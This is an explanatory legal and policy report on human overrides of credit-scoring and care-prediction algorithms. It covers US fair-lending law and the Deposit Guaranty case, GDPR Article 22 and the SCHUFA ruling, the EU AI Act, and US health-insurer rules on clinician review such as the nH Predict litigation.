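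On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't discuss overrides. It still recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, keep adequate documentation and listen to the people who use the model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. It isn't enforceable, although supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin, including the advice on maximum override rates.

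Examination manuals now contain much of the remaining detail. The FDIC's credit card manual directs examiners to review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the reports on them, and determine whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans. A bank could probably keep fewer records than before without breaching the 2026 guidance, but would then find it harder to defend itself against a discrimination claim.

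### How can overrides discriminate?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act has similar rules for housing-related loans. Treating an applicant differently on one of the prohibited grounds is called disparate treatment.

If a bank decides by score alone, it can use two applicants' different scores to explain why only one got the loan. Overrides remove that simple explanation. According to the OCC's bulletin, staff could also treat applicants unequally before they are scored, by describing similar credit information more favourably for some or by helping only some of them improve their applications.

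Suppose 200 applicants in each of two groups fail the score. Underwriters approve 20 people in group A and eight in group B:

Low-side override rate, group A = 20 / 200 = 10%

Low-side override rate, group B = 8 / 200 = 4%

If underwriters were equally likely to approve people in both groups, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2–3% of the time. That is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in how many applicants had a valid reason for an exception.

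Suppose the bank permits a low-side override only for applicants with substantial savings. Here are two possible explanations for the same override rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Savings differ** | | |
| Failing applicants with enough savings | 40 | 16 |
| Share of them approved | 50% | 50% |
| **Treatment differs** | | |
| Failing applicants with enough savings | 40 | 40 |
| Share of them approved | 50% | 20% |

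If savings explain the gap, the lender would need to show that it had its policy on savings in advance, had a business reason for it, and applied it the same way to both groups. If equally qualified people in group B were less likely to get an exception, the lender would need another legitimate reason for the difference, with evidence from the files. A reason that nobody recorded at the time would be difficult to defend.

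The lender also needs evidence about the 372 people it refused. According to the OCC's bulletin, examiners might take an approved override and look for refused applicants from another group with similar scores. For example, they might find that an underwriter approved a white applicant with a score of 642 and $8,000 in savings, but refused a Black applicant with a score of 644 and $9,000. If the underwriter asked only the first applicant about savings, the second file might not mention them. A reason code on every override won't reveal this problem, because the lender may have no record of exceptions that staff never considered.

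### The case against Deposit Guaranty

In 1999 the US government sued Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which operated in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, over home improvement loans. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, the bank scored about two-thirds of applications for these loans, and its loan officers had broad discretion to override the score in either direction. From 1995 to 1997 the bank turned down African-American applicants far more often than white ones:

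| | Applications | Denied | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 5,513 | 493 | 8.9% |
| African-American applicants | 2,597 | 830 | 32.0% |

These figures include applications that the bank didn't score, and they don't adjust for differences in applicants' finances. The OCC had tried to account for those differences when it examined the bank, and had concluded that African-American applicants for scored loans were at least three times as likely to be rejected as white applicants who were similar on the other neutral factors the bank used.

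The government alleged that loan officers made high-side overrides more often, and low-side overrides less often, for African-American applicants. Each officer could decide without a central check, and the bank applied its criteria inconsistently, documented decisions poorly and monitored too little.

The bank denied discriminating and said legitimate reasons explained the disparities. It settled without a trial or an admission of liability, so no court ruled on the OCC's analysis. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, it paid $3 million into a compensation fund. The parties based that sum on an estimated average of $12,000 per denied application, which implies about 250 applications.

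Another bank, First American, had by then taken over Deposit Guaranty and moved underwriting decisions from the branches to a central unit. Senior underwriters there reviewed every refusal, and a committee checked decisions each week for consistency. First American also limited the percentage of overrides and allowed only a few senior managers to make policy-level overrides. The settlement barred the bank from giving branch loan officers subjective discretion over home improvement loans for the agreement's term, normally three years.

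The case is good evidence that uncontrolled overrides carry legal risk, but it doesn't show that following the score would have been fair. The settlement also barred the bank from using its old scoring system. A bank that prohibits overrides can still discriminate through the factors in its model or the help staff give applicants.

The Justice Department alleged that between 2011 and 2013 BancorpSouth gave loan officers wide discretion over mortgage approvals and prices, and that this led the bank to deny African-American applicants at significantly higher rates than white ones.

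### What changed for disparate impact in 2026?

For decades lenders also risked disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A neutral policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender either has no adequate business reason for it or could meet the same need in a less discriminatory way. In the earlier example, making exceptions only for people with savings might have had this effect on group B, even if underwriters applied the policy perfectly.

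In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, removed disparate impact from its Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau says the Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability", HousingWire reported. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule.

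NCLC (2026), a consumer legal advocacy group, criticises the CFPB for departing from 50 years of consistent authority. Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new interpretation.

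The rule doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, and the US Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. A lender could therefore still face such a claim over a mortgage or a home improvement loan. State law may also allow one.

The rule also does not permit staff to treat similar applicants differently. The government accused Deposit Guaranty of intentional discrimination, so it could bring a similar case today. Statistics can still help to prove disparate treatment, and the gap between groups A and B would still be a reason to look at individual files. *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026), in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, describes a shift in legal risk towards how lenders make and document their decisions. If that is right, overrides have become a larger share of the remaining risk, because individual employees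 make them and have to explain them.

### What reasons must a refused applicant get?

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach the required score. If the lender uses both a score and human judgement, the regulation's official commentary ties the reasons to the stage at which the application failed:

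| What happened | What the reasons must relate to |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the score, and the lender refused her for that | Factors in the score |
| She passed the score, but an underwriter refused her | Factors the underwriter reviewed |
| She had a borderline score, and an underwriter refused her after a review | Both |

Suppose an applicant scores 690, above a lender's cut-off of 650. The underwriter phones her employer, learns that her job ends next month and declines the loan. The refusal letter has to give employment as the reason, even if employment also counted towards her score. If the lender's software automatically lists whatever lowered her score most, the letter might cite her credit card balances instead. She could then spend months paying those down without fixing the problem that led to the refusal.

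A high-side override therefore needs a recorded reason that the lender can state in the letter. If an underwriter declines an applicant because of a bad feeling, the lender has nothing specific to disclose. It can't solve this by searching the applicant's file afterwards for a more respectable reason, because it must disclose the reasons it actually relied on. This is a strong practical argument for prohibiting high-side overrides based on intuition.

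If the refusal was based even partly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to identify the credit bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. A correction may come too late for her to buy the house or car she wanted.

### When does a limit block a good override?

A credit score can be badly wrong if the information behind it is wrong. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 report to Congress on the accuracy of credit reports found that about 5% of consumers had an error serious enough that it might have made them pay more for credit. If another person's unpaid debt appears on an applicant's report and lowers her score from 670 to 630, she falls below a cut-off of 650.

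Correcting the report isn't an override, so in principle a limit on overrides shouldn't affect her. But a credit bureau may take weeks to investigate a dispute. In the meantime, an underwriter may have convincing proof that the debt isn't hers but be able to approve the loan only by overriding the score. If the bank has already reached its monthly limit, the underwriter has to refuse a loan that would have met the bank's own rules if the report had been accurate.

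A lender can avoid this by not counting corrections of documented data errors towards the limit. It should require evidence for each correction and have a second person check it. Otherwise, staff could get round the limit by describing ordinary overrides as corrections.

The data about people with thin credit files, who have borrowed little or not at all, may be accurate, but there isn't much of it. The OCC's handbook notes that people seeking credit for the first time may be less risky than those with poor credit histories, and that predicting whether they will repay takes different data and methods. An underwriter who looks at a recent immigrant's rent payments and bank statements may learn a lot that the score couldn't take into account. The experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that discretion is most useful in such cases, although it studied credit between businesses.

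A limit on overrides would also be a crude way to control this discretion. Suppose 50 of 200 failing applicants have thin credit files, and 20 of those 50 would repay as reliably as people just above the cut-off. A 5% limit on low-side overrides allows only ten approvals, so at least ten of the 20 would be rejected even if underwriters chose perfectly. The lender would do better to offer everyone with a thin file a second assessment based on rent, income and bank transactions. It would still have to test whether that assessment predicts repayment and complies with fair-lending law.

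Limits cause more trouble when managers divide them between employees. Suppose a bank has 50 underwriters, each of whom sees 40 failing applicants a month, and 4% of those applicants deserve an override on average. A 5% limit allows 100 overrides a month, and the bank needs about 80 on average. If deserving cases arrive at random, the bank will need more than 100 in only about 1% of months. But an underwriter with a personal limit of two will see more than two deserving cases in about 21% of months, and will then have to turn away good applicants.

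A fixed limit can also hide a failing model. If a bank stops all overrides once they reach 5%, the rate can't rise further to warn managers that the model is getting worse. It would be safer to require managers to review the reasons for overrides and their results when the rate reaches 5%, and to let well-documented overrides continue during the review. A bank that does enforce a fixed limit should at least record the overrides that staff requested but couldn't make.

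In Europe, a very tight limit on overrides carries a further legal risk. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a lender whose staff almost always follow the score may find it hard to argue that a person made the decision.

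## Does a reviewer who must follow the score count as a human decision-maker?

A reviewer who must follow the score probably does not count as a human decision-maker under European data protection law. The law restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Regulators treat a reviewer as meaningfully involved only if she can change the result. If a lender punishes her for approving anyone who fails the score, she may not be able to do so in practice. But the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on a penalty for overriding, so part of this argument is inference.

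### What does Article 22 restrict?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The applicant doesn't have to object for the rule to apply. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, treats Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle". An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if:

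- it needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data, which a solely automated decision can use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European health insurer would therefore find it harder than a lender to defend a fully automated refusal, and would have more reason to insist that a person had decided.

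Penalising underwriters for overriding the score casts doubt on a lender's claim that an underwriter decided the application. If the lender instead admits that software decided it, the applicant can ask for a person to review the refusal, but that person may have the same targets as the underwriter.

### Authority and competence

Regulators' main test for human involvement comes from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. When the draft came out, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained in *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* that an organisation can't avoid Article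 22 of the GDPR by having staff rubber-stamp the software's output.

The authority to override the score doesn't have to belong to the first person who sees the file. A junior underwriter who needs a senior colleague's signature for a low-side override can still be part of a human decision if she can easily refer the case and the colleague reads it. The test also doesn't require unlimited discretion. A lender that prohibits overrides based on intuition but allows those based on verified savings leaves its staff free to act on relevant evidence.

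A hard cap is harder to defend. Suppose 200 applicants fail a lender's score each month and the lender caps low-side overrides at 5%, so underwriters can approve ten of them. If they have used all ten overrides by the 140th applicant, nobody can change the refusals for the remaining 60. Under the same policy, the first 140 applicants may have had a human decision-maker and the rest may not.

The guidelines don't cover bonuses or performance reviews, but a large enough penalty can have the same effect as a cap. At the highest penalty in the earlier model, the care coordinator had no more influence on the result than an employee whose software has no override button. Smaller penalties left her some influence, though less than she should have had, and nobody has said how much influence a reviewer needs to count as a human decision-maker.

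Reviewers may also lack the competence to disagree with a score because they have too little information or time. An underwriter who sees only a score and a recommended decision has no basis for disagreeing, even if her employer would welcome it. A reviewer with two minutes per file may have the documents but no time to read them. The rapid sign-off of denials at Cigna, a US health insurer, would raise this problem if it happened in Europe.

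### How did a credit score become a decision?

SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

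The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
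2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That was significant enough.

The Court concluded that producing the score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

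The court supported this reading by pointing out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Each company could refer the applicant to the other, and neither would explain the score.

The judgment allows credit scoring, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions, and the safeguards that go with it, whenever lenders rely so heavily on its scores. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

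The result also depends on evidence about what banks do. The score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact on this point (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice took that finding from the German court without checking it. In another case, a credit bureau could try to show that its customers often lend to people with low scores.

### What does this imply for a lender that penalises overrides?

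Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores almost every time. That goes further than the Court did. The Court classified SCHUFA's score as an automated decision, but did not decide whether the bank's refusal was also automated or examine how bank employees worked.

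The following argument is therefore an inference. Suppose a lender cuts underwriters' bonuses if they approve people with low scores from an outside credit bureau. Underwriters will refuse more of these people, and it will be easier to show that the lender draws strongly on the score. The lender's pay policy could then leave the bureau in breach of Article 22, even though the bureau had no say in it.

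The reasoning applies less closely if the lender calculates its own score, because one company then has all the information and could explain the refusal. But the applicant could argue more directly that the underwriter lacked the authority that regulators require. An adherence target, a warning letter or a ranking of staff by overrides would be useful evidence.

The share of applicants below the cut-off whom the lender refuses matters more than the overall override rate, because the German court's finding concerned people with low scores. In the OCC's sample table, the bank refused 500 of the 572 applicants below the cut-off, or 87%. A 5% cap on low-side overrides would guarantee a refusal rate of at least 95%, and a 2% cap at least 98%. The Court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all cases". A lender can't improve its position by making more high-side overrides, since these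 don't affect applicants below the cut-off.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are powerless, since they may simply agree with the score. The lender could find out what part the penalty plays by exempting a random half of its underwriters from it. Suppose those under the penalty approve 2% of failing applicants, and those without it approve 8%:

Refusals due to the penalty = 8% − 2% = 6 per 100 failing applicants

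A lender that got this result would struggle to argue that its underwriters were free to decide. If both groups approved 2%, the lender would have good evidence that the underwriters followed the score because they agreed with it, though they would still need to have read the files.

### What have courts and regulators done since?

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court came closest to addressing staff discretion in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The Austrian public employment service wanted to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which would affect the help they got. A lower court had found that the decisions were not solely automated, because advisers had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court held that this didn't settle the matter. Calculating the estimate could itself be the automated decision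 if the advisers relied heavily on it, so the lower court had to examine how much they did.

The case matters for lenders with their own models because the employment service would have both run the software and employed the advisers, which suggests that SCHUFA isn't limited to scores from an outside company. But the case was about how far staff would rely on an estimate, not about punishing them for departing from it.

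The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already, in April 2023, examined Uber's claim that employees reviewed its decisions to cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. The court found that the employees' part in most of the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that they had the knowledge or influence to affect the outcome. A lender in a similar dispute would probably have to prove what its reviewers did.

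On the day of the SCHUFA judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner warned that it would affect AI in many other fields. In his view, the person who makes the final decision needs expertise and enough time to question the machine's suggestion. In 2025 his office fined a financial company €492,000 after its software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit and the company had failed to explain the refusals properly. The company did not claim that a human reviewer had made the decisions, so the case shows what an organisation owes applicants once Article 22 applies, but offers little guidance on when it applies.

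The Court of Justice ruled on explanations again in February 2025, in a case involving the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the bureau claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the bureau's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

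If a lender cannot establish that a human was involved in the decision, it needs a valid exception, a way for applicants to reach someone who can reverse the refusal, and an explanation of how the score led to the refusal.

### What does the EU AI Act add?

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts separate duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

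These duties cover only some of the models in this subject:

| Use | Is it high-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or credit score | Yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Setting prices for car insurance, or valuing injury claims | Not listed |
| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services | Yes, if done by or for a public authority |
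| Predicting a patient's length of stay for a private insurer | Probably not, unless the tool is a regulated medical device |

The list would therefore not cover a European equivalent of Colossus, and it might not cover a private insurer's version of nH Predict, although both tools affect how much people receive.

Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly forbid an employer to penalise an override. Article 14 is mainly about design, so a software company that provides a working override button has probably complied even if its customer fires staff for using it. Article 26 gives a stronger basis for objecting to penalties because it requires overseers to have authority and support. An overseer who expects a bad review for reversing an output arguably lacks the first and certainly lacks the second. But the same article leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources, and a lender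 would argue that reviewing the quality of overrides is ordinary management. It would have a good case if it assessed whether each override was justified, but a poor one if it only counted them.

Lenders and life and health insurers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. That description should include any adherence target, because the target affects whether the oversight will work. A lender that left it out would give the regulator a misleading description.

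The Act could also apply to the monitoring of staff. It classes AI that employers use to evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so a model that rated underwriters partly on their overrides would itself need human oversight. A spreadsheet that counted overrides would not need this oversight, although it might affect underwriters in the same way.

None of this helps an underwriter yet, because the Act's high-risk duties have been delayed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, had approved amendments postponing the duties for uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until the credit-scoring duties apply,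 Article 22 remains the main European rule on whether a lender's human reviewer counts as a real one.

### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

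| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated loan refusal using ordinary data | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Decisions using health data | Tightly restricted | Tightly restricted |
| Test for human involvement | Authority and competence to change the decision, from regulators' guidance | "Meaningful human involvement", from the Act itself |
| What a refused applicant can do | Ask for human intervention, give her view, contest the decision | Largely the same |

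Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, explains that the UK rules apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The Act requires anyone deciding whether there was meaningful involvement to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. That should help an applicant whose lender relied heavily on a score.

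The ICO's earlier guidance on AI warned that decisions may count as solely automated, even with a human reviewer, if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes a similar expectation that, when employers use AI to hire people, someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Neither test mentions penalties, but a lender that punished reviewers for disagreeing with the system would find it harder to pass either one.

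There is some evidence that organisations often fail to involve humans meaningfully. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. The rate of failure among lenders could be quite different, because underwriters generally have more training in using a score than hiring managers do.

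The UK reform improves lenders' incentives. In the EU, a lender that can't rely on an exception has to show that a person made the decision, which tempts it to hire reviewers for appearance's sake. A UK lender can usually admit that software decided and spend the money on a proper review for people who object. But that review does little good if the lender caps how many refusals the reviewer may reverse. Fewer applicants will also benefit, because many people never challenge a refusal, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed.

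The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 to reflect the new Act. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe, another law firm, expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. If that code covered incentives and performance reviews, even in one sentence, it would settle more of this question than anything in the current law.

### Will the EU change Article 22?

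The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws that would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The proposal also addressed the word "necessary" in the contract exception. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated decision isn't necessary if an underwriter could have made it just as well. Under the proposal, the lender could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision. The lender would then have much less need to claim that its reviewers made the decisions, and the argument about penalties would concern the people who handle complaints instead.

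Governments have gone back and forth on changing Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. But the Council of the EU's draft of 21 May (2026) again proposed letting organisations automate decisions that a human could also take. It added that an organisation with several equally effective automated options should use the least intrusive one.

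EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own, which it had not done by late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply unchanged.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

All these rules are based on the assumption that a person with enough authority will catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this assumption is mostly wrong. He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that staff keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

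Green cites evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They defer to wrong outputs, override right ones and often can't tell how reliable a prediction is. If so, Green argues, a rule requiring oversight doesn't provide the protection it is meant to. It may also do harm, because an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify a system that would otherwise be too risky to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the software company can blame the person assigned to oversee it.

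He would require an organisation to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that the kind of oversight it proposes works in practice. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that evidence and reject the system.

Part of Green's claim fits the evidence on overrides well. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm, so giving people authority isn't enough to make them good overseers. But the Allegheny County hotline staff and the lenders with a slider did better. The claim is too strong if it means that people can't oversee algorithms anywhere, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence that they can in a particular place.

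Human reviewers also do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human in an automated process may be there to give reasons, take responsibility or treat the affected person with dignity. An applicant may reasonably want to explain herself to someone even if that person is no more accurate than the score. This reply works best when the law specifies which purpose the reviewer serves. A reviewer hired to listen to applicants needs different skills from one hired to find faults in a model, and employing the first shouldn't count as proof that someone is looking for those faults.

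The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone, because builders of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check their data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, a lender may escape the restriction entirely by showing that a person was meaningfully involved, even if she didn't improve the decisions.

Green's proposal would also be hard to apply to private companies. The public doesn't vote on a bank's credit model, and a small lender might not be able to afford an experiment on its underwriters. A supervisor could instead ask lenders for evidence, perhaps starting with the largest ones and with the share of mistaken refusals that their reviewers catch.

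His argument is strongest where employers penalise staff for overriding the score. Suppose a score wrongly marks 100 applicants for refusal, and reviewers who are free to disagree would approve 60 of them. With an adherence target, they approve ten. The lender has the same number of reviewers, the same written policy and the same override button in both cases, so it can describe its oversight to a regulator in the same words. But with the target, 50 more people are refused a loan they should have got. Dropping the requirement for human review wouldn't help them. Someone refused because of another person's debt still needs to reach an employee who can correct the mistake without losing a bonus.

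## What must US health insurers leave to clinicians?

US health insurers must generally leave the decision to deny care to a physician or another qualified clinician, who has to consider the patient's individual condition. Insurers may still use software to predict how much care a patient will need. Few rules cover whether they can reward clinicians for matching those predictions or punish them for departing from them. A lawsuit over nH Predict, one such tool, may produce the best evidence on this practice, because a court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff involved.

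### Medicare Advantage since 2024

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage plans in April 2023, effective January 2024. A plan must apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and can add its own only where Medicare's are incomplete. It must publish any criteria it adds and the evidence for them.

To decide whether care is medically necessary, the plan must consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. If it expects to refuse coverage, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case first. The reviewer can work for the plan or its contractor, and doesn't need to share the treating doctor's specialty.

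A predicted length of stay isn't enough to decide whether a patient qualifies for more days in a nursing home. Medicare covers the stay if, among other conditions, she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient. If similar patients typically left after 17 days, that is some evidence of when she will stop needing this care, but the plan must check whether she still needs it.

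In February 2024, CMS said in written answers to insurers' questions that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but can't end coverage because of the prediction alone. Before the plan sends the notice that coverage is ending, it has to reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies. If the prediction is 17 days and the notes from day 15 show that she still needs daily therapy, the plan has to keep paying. If she has recovered by day 12, it can stop sooner than the algorithm predicted.

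The word "alone" leaves insurers some room. A medical director who reads the estimate first, then searches the notes for reasons to agree with it, has formally reassessed the patient. CMS also didn't address performance goals in these answers. A plan could probably use a target like naviHealth's without breaking the rules if every denial was correct. If the target led to wrong denials, regulators would have to find them case by case.

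CMS wants plans to control costs. UnitedHealth Group points out in its court filings that the agency, in its 2023 rule, described utilisation management as an important way to "reduce inappropriate utilization". In November 2024 CMS proposed a further rule on AI, aimed mainly at preventing discrimination, but didn't adopt it when it finalised other changes in April 2025.

### The older rule against rules of thumb

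The principle that Medicare must judge each patient individually is much older than the software. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1986), a federal court in Connecticut considered Medicare's refusal to cover physical therapy for nursing-home patients. Medicare's claims contractors had used informal presumptions about whole groups of patients, whatever the individual's condition. The court held that this was unlawful and that Medicare had to assess what each patient needed.

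Medicare's manual for these contractors now prohibits rules of thumb. For example, a reviewer can't refuse nursing-home care just because the patient can walk a certain number of feet. Reviewers also can't rely solely on general inferences about patients with similar diagnoses, or on general data about how much care people use.

A length-of-stay model comes close to doing what that last rule prohibits, because it infers what one patient needs from what happened to similar patients. An insurer could reply that nH Predict is far more individual than the presumptions in *Fox* because it uses many details about each patient. This is a good reason to let staff use the prediction, but a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about many individual patients.

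*Fox* is a district court decision, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It concerned traditional Medicare, but it matters for Medicare Advantage because those plans must cover what traditional Medicare covers, and because CMS's rules now require a similar individual assessment.

### What have the states added?

California's SB 1120, which its supporters called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, was an early attempt by a state to restrict algorithms in coverage decisions. Other states have followed with narrower or stricter versions:

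| Law | In force from | Main restriction | Does it cover staff incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a physician or another competent licensed professional can decide medical necessity. Software can't deny, delay or modify care on that ground. | No |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system can't make a denial, "wholly or partly". | No, but an older Texas rule does |
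| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software can't deny, delay or modify care, or replace a clinician's role in the decision. | No |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI can't be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity. | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement, and can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation. | Not expressly |

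These differences would matter in a case like the one Ross and Herman documented, in which the medical director cited both the prediction and Medicare's criteria. Nebraska's law would probably allow that, because the prediction wasn't the sole basis for the denial. In California, the insurer would have to show that the director made the decision and used the patient's own records. Texas's law is the strictest as written, but an insurer would argue that the director made the whole decision and the software only informed it.

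Arizona's law gives a patient the best argument against an adherence target because it requires a director to use independent judgement. A director who could lose a bonus for departing from a prediction is arguably not doing so. But the law doesn't define independence in terms of pay or job security, so a court would have to accept that the risk of losing a bonus makes a director less independent.

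Texas has a more direct rule, which predates the current interest in AI. It bars utilisation review companies from basing their employees' pay, evaluations or performance standards on the volume of denials or on reductions in patients' length of stay. An insurer might argue that a target for matching a predicted length of stay isn't a target for reducing stays, but that argument would be weaker if managers never objected to stays that were shorter than predicted.

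Federal rules also bar most private health plans outside Medicare from basing hiring, promotion, dismissal or pay on how likely someone is to support denials. This clearly covers a medical director who gets a bonus for refusing claims. It is less clear whether it covers a care coordinator who can't deny anything but has a length-of-stay target.

The state laws don't cover many patients. States generally can't regulate the health plans that large employers fund themselves, and federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage. The patients whose stays naviHealth managed would therefore get little help from any law in the table. California's AB 1979 doesn't help them either, because it applies to health facilities rather than insurers.

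### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

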